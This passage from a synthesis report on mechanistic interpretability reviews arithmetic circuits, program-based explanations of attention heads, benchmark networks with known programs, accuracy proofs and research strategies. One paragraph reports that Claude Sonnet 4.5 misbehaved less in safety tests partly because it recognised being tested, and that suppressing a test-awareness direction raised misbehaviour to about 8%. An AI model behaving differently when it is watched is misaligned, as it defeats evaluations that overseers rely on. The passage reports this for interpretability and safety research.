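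Word problems add a stage, because the model must first work out which operation to use. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that language models form an abstract representation of the operation before carrying it out, and later work found that this representation stays the same when the wording changes. For direct arithmetic, Mamidanna and colleagues identified a small set of attention connections that bring the numbers to the last position.

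These findings agree with those from the small networks on one important point, that fetching a value and calculating with it look like separate steps. They don't show that pretrained models bind names to values the way the 17-line network does. In (4 + 5) * 3, the 9 has no name and is the only intermediate value, so the model never has to choose between several stored values. A fair test would give a pretrained model many names, change the value of one, and check whether a swap at the predicted place changes only the answers that depend on that name.

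### Replacing attention with Python

The studies so far began with a task and looked for a program inside the model. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead asked a language model to write a short Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. This is the kind of automation that Stephen Casper had called for, and it cost about $150.

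For each head, the researchers recorded which tokens it attended to in simple children's stories. They gave a summary of the strongest connections to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a program to predict the head's attention pattern on any given sentence. Claude could then revise the program once, after seeing where it had done well and badly. Finally, the researchers matched each head with the program that best predicted its attention, chosen from all those written for heads in the same model.

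They scored a program by adding up the smaller of the real and predicted weights for every pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives 70% of its attention to one token and 30% to another, and the program predicts 50% for each, the score is (0.5 + 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.5), or 0.67. A score of 0.67 means that the program puts about a fifth of the attention on the wrong tokens.

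The main text gives average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, so these averages are best treated as approximate. BERT, which can attend to both earlier and later tokens, was harder to describe. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. This suggests that many heads follow a few common patterns, but also that the head a program was written for is a poor guide to which heads it explains.

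To test whether a program that matched a head's pattern could also replace the head, Hayes and colleagues inserted the programs into the running models, starting with the best matches. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models other than BERT. Using programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced.

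Programs could replace 30 to 40% of the models' heads without a significant drop in accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do, but their own comparison undercuts that claim. When they deleted the same heads instead, accuracy was nearly the same until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Over that range, accuracy on these questions can't be used to distinguish a good program from a missing head. Many of the easiest heads to imitate attend mainly to the first token and may contribute very little.

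Perplexity is a more sensitive test. Replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, though in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. So some of the programs capture something the models use. Accuracy on the questions fell at higher levels of replacement, which the researchers attribute mainly to heads whose programs fit poorly. A substantial fraction of heads scored below 60%.

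The programs also describe only where a head attends. They don't describe what information it copies from there, which the network's own weights still determine, or the neurons, which do most of the computation when a model adds numbers. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best programs are not very complex. As with Alpaca, the networks are large and the matched programs are simple, though here there are hundreds of programs. Nobody yet has a way to combine them into an account of how the model answers a question.

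### A real model on a few inputs, or a small model?

Most of these studies test a large model on a very narrow set of inputs, such as sums of two numbers. On an online forum, a commenter criticised work that explains models only on narrow inputs. A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether the commenter meant that studying a real model this way is no better than training a small model on those inputs alone and interpreting that.

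The Redwood researcher mostly agreed with that view and suggested that, by default, researchers choose a set of inputs, train a model to do well on them, and interpret the result. The discussion was about a well-known study of how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one named person gives something to another, like the sentences about Juana and Kristi. After skimming between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text, the researcher thought that sentences of exactly that form were far from central to what the model had learned to do.

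The critic said they might prefer the toy model because of superposition. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, so the features and the circuits that use them overlap. On a narrow set of inputs, many of the overlapping circuits stay inactive and the remaining one looks simple. A wider range of inputs may activate the others, and the original explanation may then prove misleading. A small model trained on one task may have enough capacity to avoid overlap. If it doesn't, the overlap will show up as behaviour that the explanation doesn't account for. The critic accepted that the toy model therefore avoids one of the main difficulties of real models and may not resemble them.

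Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some support to the worry about overlap. When the researchers examined connections between features across all inputs, many of the strongest connections were between features that had no clear relation to each other and might never be active together. In the addition study, the connections became mostly readable after the researchers kept only the features that were active on sums. Restricting the inputs made the circuit easier to understand partly because it left out real parts of the network.

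But the same study found something that research on a toy model would have missed. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in text with no plus sign. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, where the model had to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

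A small network trained on sums could not have revealed this, because it would never have seen a citation, and the researchers would also have missed it if they had stopped at the original sums. Redwood's researcher made the related point that when a model behaves oddly on narrow inputs, the reason will probably involve how it behaves more broadly. Researchers studying a particular large model can therefore reasonably look for a mechanism on narrow inputs, but they also need to test it on broader ones. The Alpaca researchers did some of this testing when they changed the prices, the surrounding text and the form of the answer. The Haiku researchers went further by looking for their adding feature in text that was not written as arithmetic.

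## When is a move to a richer program warranted?

Researchers have no agreed rule for when to leave a simple task, so a reviewer who wants to judge such a move needs something to check. Six conditions would each make it more convincing:

| Condition | What to check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known algorithm | The method has recovered the program of a network that someone built to run it | Published |
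| Rival programs | Some test has separated the main rivals, or shown that the simple task can't | Synthesis |
| Failures | The explanation accounts for the cases where the network or the match fails | Published |
| New feature | The richer program has a feature that the simple one lacks, and the researchers name it | Synthesis |
| Prediction | The researchers wrote down what they expected before running the experiment | Partly published |
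| One change | Only the program, the network or the range of inputs becomes more complex | Synthesis |

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) discusses validating an explanation by checking it against known algorithms, using it to make predictions, and using it to explain failures. It also warns of the risk in studying only toy models. Using these tests to decide when to leave a task goes beyond the paper and is also this report's synthesis.

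Researchers can explore a richer program at any time. The conditions matter once they claim that the program matches a network, or that a result differs from the simple case because the program is richer. An unmet condition can also be a reason to switch tasks. For example, XOR has so few inputs that a researcher who can't tell two programs apart on it needs a different task.

Reviewers also need access to the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator that reads interpretability reports and runs the code behind them. They tried it on 30 pieces of work, 20 of them by AI agents. More than 90% had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence, which includes whether the evidence supports the claims. These rates are pushed up by counting a failure if any of the evaluator's three runs found one.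 The evaluator agreed with human experts on over 80% of checks, but only about 45% when it couldn't see or run the code. Careful checking is feasible but slow, as the human experts needed 2.2 hours per piece on average.

### Networks with a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs written in the RASP language directly into transformer weights, without training.

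One program compiled with Tracr computes, at each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each token 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr turns the marking step into a layer of neurons and the averaging step into an attention head. It also reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, so the researchers know where each one is. If an interpretability method locates the marks somewhere else, its result is wrong.

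Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and their variables never overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network that computes the share of x's still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same activity as the original. The compiled network had recorded each token's destination by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. The researchers therefore no longer knew exactly how the more realistic network worked.

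In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to run a chosen program. They assigned each part of the program to a part of the network, ran interchange interventions during training, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the program's. This wasn't enough, because networks could reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% while parts with no role in the program still affected the answer.

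To see how, suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three parts:

A = 3x + 2

B = x

C = −x

Only A has a counterpart in the program. If the base input is 1, the parts are 5, 1 and −1, which sum to an output of 5. Replacing A with its value from a run with x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program predicts, and the prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs. But replacing only B with its value from that run gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B affects the output even though the program has no counterpart for it.

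Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the unassigned parts during training and penalised the network if its answer changed. Anyone testing a program on an ordinary network can also do these swaps and check whether the answer changes. A perfect IIA shows that the chosen parts behave as the program specifies, but finding out whether anything is missing from the program requires swapping the unassigned parts too.

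Their collection contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The weights resemble those of naturally trained networks much more closely than Tracr's do. The researchers used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found little difference between the two.

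### Would a good score carry over?

A method that succeeds on these networks may still fail on a language model. Each network is small and runs one program, while a language model does many things with overlapping parts. Lindner and colleagues call evaluations on compiled networks a "minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues describe theirs as a worst-case analysis. In their view, a method that can't find the right circuit in these networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced models.

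A method's failure on these networks is a good reason for suspicion, but someone should find the cause before discarding the method. Two of the methods that did worse than ACDC rely on gradients, which measure how much a small change in one part would affect the output. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfect scores on both kinds of swap. A method could therefore do badly because of that training, and might do better on a natural network.

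The known circuits may not be entirely right either. When the researchers set activity to zero instead of swapping it, parts outside the circuits did affect the output. They point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, so this result is hard to interpret.

These problems come from a trade-off. Nobody can be sure which program an ordinarily trained network has learned, but forcing a network to learn a particular program may make it unusual. Testing a method on both kinds of network is better than relying on one.

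There is a more immediate gap for alignment maps. InterpBench specifies which attention heads and neuron layers carry each variable, but not which directions within them, and it leaves tests of DAS to future work. Good results for circuit-finding methods don't establish whether a fitted rotation finds the right variable.

### Measuring an explanation by the proof it supports

Even a reliable method can produce an explanation with gaps. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured such gaps in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by trying to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. If people understand the network well, the proof should be short and the bound should be close to the true accuracy.

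A set of 151 small transformers was trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.44. In the sequence [12, 40, 7, 39], the 40 gets about 77% of the attention, the 39 gets about 23%, and the others get almost none, so the network copies mostly 40, which is the right answer. A harder case is [40, 39, 39, 39]. By this simplified calculation, the 40 gets 53% of the attention and the three 39s together get 47%, so the right answer is only narrowly ahead.

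The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the network consists of one attention head and a direct path around it. For such a network, Gross and colleagues showed that success on certain simplified sequences guarantees success on the original sequence. Each simplified sequence keeps the largest and last numbers and contains at most one other value. For [12, 40, 7, 39], they include [12, 40, 12, 39] and [7, 40, 7, 39]. The number of cases now scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the proof can reuse many intermediate results.

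The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number. They avoid checking every combination of three numbers, but have to assume the worst case for anything they don't calculate.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
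| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick shows how understanding can improve a guarantee. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y plus or minus 0.1, where y is between 0 and 10. Adding the worst case of each part gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, which is impossible because y would have to be 0 and 10 at once. If we know that the second part varies mainly with y, we can add its average, −y, to the first part before looking for the worst case. The y terms cancel, leaving the correct worst case of −0.1.

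The remaining gap comes from parts of the network that the explanation treats as noise. For [40, 39, 39, 39], 40 leads 39 by only about 1.5 in output score, and the direct path adds scores of around 2.5, which could put 39 ahead. This path barely affects accuracy in practice, but a proof that doesn't calculate its exact effect has to allow for 39 coming out ahead.

These allowances add up quickly. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the attention head's matrices separately, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate. Errors would have more chances to accumulate in deeper networks, so this measure suits a simple task much better than a richer program.

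Proofs of a model's accuracy can still help a researcher decide whether to leave the simple task. The researcher can report a proof's length alongside the accuracy it guarantees, since checking every input gives a perfect guarantee but shows no understanding. The sequences that a short proof can't cover also show where the explanation needs work. But there is no natural threshold for moving on. Someone who demanded 99% guaranteed accuracy might never leave this task, and the researchers who tried this approach reported that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about it.

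### Tasks on which rival programs disagree

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, ask for better tests of symbolic representation, mainly to understand human minds. Psychologists had treated abilities such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and learning from a few examples as signs that people think with symbols. Neural networks now have similar abilities, so by this argument, success at such tasks no longer shows whether a mind or a network uses symbols internally.

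They recommend tasks that differ enough from a language model's training data and put people and machines on a roughly equal footing. They also want researchers to compare errors, response times, uncertainty and what people or models can put into words, as well as accuracy. One example shows that several rules can fit the same evidence. Suppose someone learns that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must suggest another. A learner who thinks of a number line might offer "3,4 -> 5", while one who expects valid strings to share characters might offer "3,4 -> 3". Researchers can tell these learners apart by their suggestions, even though both rules fit the original string.

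The same idea applies to matching programs with networks, where rival programs can also disagree about the effects of interventions. Before training anything, a researcher can run the rival programs on the planned swaps and count how often their predictions differ. If two programs disagree on 2% of swaps, a network that runs one of them perfectly will still score 0.98 for the other, a gap that ordinary noise could easily hide. If they disagree on half the swaps, the wrong program will score only 0.5.

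This check takes very little work because the programs are short, and it also helps the researcher decide whether to move. If rival programs never disagree on a simple task, the researcher can run them on a richer one to see whether they disagree there. In the variable-binding study, for instance, researchers could detect the line-1 shortcut because it fails on about half the programs.

### Three research strategies

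How strictly to apply the conditions depends on the purpose of the research. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a practical safety goal and measuring progress on a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for that goal.

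The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's safety tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers, who only partly understood the model, found a direction in its activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda also emphasised that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

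Under this strategy, researchers have to justify starting a simple task as well as staying with it. Google DeepMind excludes toy models from the settings it recommends for open-ended exploration, because their quirks may not generalise. It says great projects on toy models are possible, but holds their goal and proxy task to "higher standards". The team tries to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, though it accepts that other projects may need longer. If a researcher reaches the time limit with nothing to test, the team suggests at most one extension, also with a fixed end.

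The strategy supports making predictions, but its requirement is looser than the table's. Researchers may choose a proxy task after exploring, as long as they then get objective evidence from it, for example by predicting what an intervention will do. The table's stricter version, writing the prediction down before the experiment, also makes it harder to reinterpret a failed prediction afterwards.

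*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later forum post, calls this approach appealing but "quietly broken". One danger is that a method can improve a score for the wrong reason. Google DeepMind acknowledges this with the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits it is about to lie. The detector would do well on a test full of such admissions but fail on real deception. Other critics told the team that major discoveries often come from curiosity, without a practical goal. That is a fair objection to applying the strategy everywhere, but it doesn't help researchers decide when to leave a particular simple task.

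Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers with that goal would demand a full explanation of a simple task and treat any unexplained part as a reason to continue. This strategy is the most favourable to staying with simple tasks, but researchers still have to decide what counts as part of the task, as they do with modular addition.

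Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI have also tried changing the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a given task didn't need and studied the small circuit that remained. The tasks were simple and made by hand, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in Python, but the networks had learned to predict code in general.

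This strategy separates the complexity of the task from that of the network, which often change together. Researchers can make the network more capable while keeping the task easy, then move to a harder task if they can still read the circuit. The main drawback so far is that networks with fewer connections are less capable. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Google DeepMind sees some progress on networks designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

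When to move on from a simple task depends partly on how soon the results need to be useful. A team that wants to test next year's models has good reason to move on after a few weeks, while a team that wants a theory of how networks compute has reason to stay longer. Neither goal is a reason to finish every simple task, and both teams would benefit from knowing whether their methods find programs that the networks actually implement.

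### From counting to variable binding

The counting networks and the transformer that reads 17-line programs are a good test of the six conditions. The researchers don't appear to have planned the two studies as a sequence, so the verdicts below are about what we can conclude from comparing them, not the quality of either study.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known algorithm | Unknown | The tests on Tracr and InterpBench networks described above don't cover fitted alignment maps |
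| Rival programs | Met for most networks | Swaps separated the main counting programs, except in the GRUs that used one token for both purposes |
| Failures | Unmet | Nobody has established why matches weaken for large numbers or why those GRUs are hard to match |
| New feature | Met | The names that matter, and their values, change with every program |
| Prediction | Unmet | Neither study appears to have drawn a prediction about binding from the counting results |
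| One change | Unmet | The program, the size of the network and the kind of input all changed |

These verdicts don't mean that Wu and colleagues should have waited. Their interventions tested the binding network directly, and their evidence that a shortcut survives alongside a general mechanism doesn't depend on anything about counting. The unmet conditions matter when we try to explain why the two kinds of transformer behave differently. The counting transformers recomputed their answer from the whole sequence, while the binding transformer passed a value along a chain. This difference could come from the task or from depth, since the counting transformers had two layers and the binding transformer had twelve.

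Training a 12-layer transformer on the counting task would help distinguish these explanations. The proof about layers gives a prediction to record before training: if the network passes a running count from each token to the next, it can't carry that count beyond about twelve positions. Swaps should therefore reveal a stored count early in a twenty-item sequence but not near its end. If they reveal no stored count anywhere, depth alone probably isn't enough to make a transformer keep one.

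Exoo and colleagues came much closer to changing one thing at a time, because they added variables to modular addition within a single network. It would have been much harder to show that the part that does the addition stayed the same across two separate networks.

Some unexplained failures in the counting study matter more for binding than others. If matches weaken for large numbers because the model had little practice with them, the problem may be specific to counting. If the alignment map causes the weakness, other studies that fit maps the same way could have the same problem. Researchers could test this by refitting the rotations with large and small numbers equally represented. If the scores for large numbers then rose to match the others, researchers would know to balance their swaps before fitting maps to a richer program.
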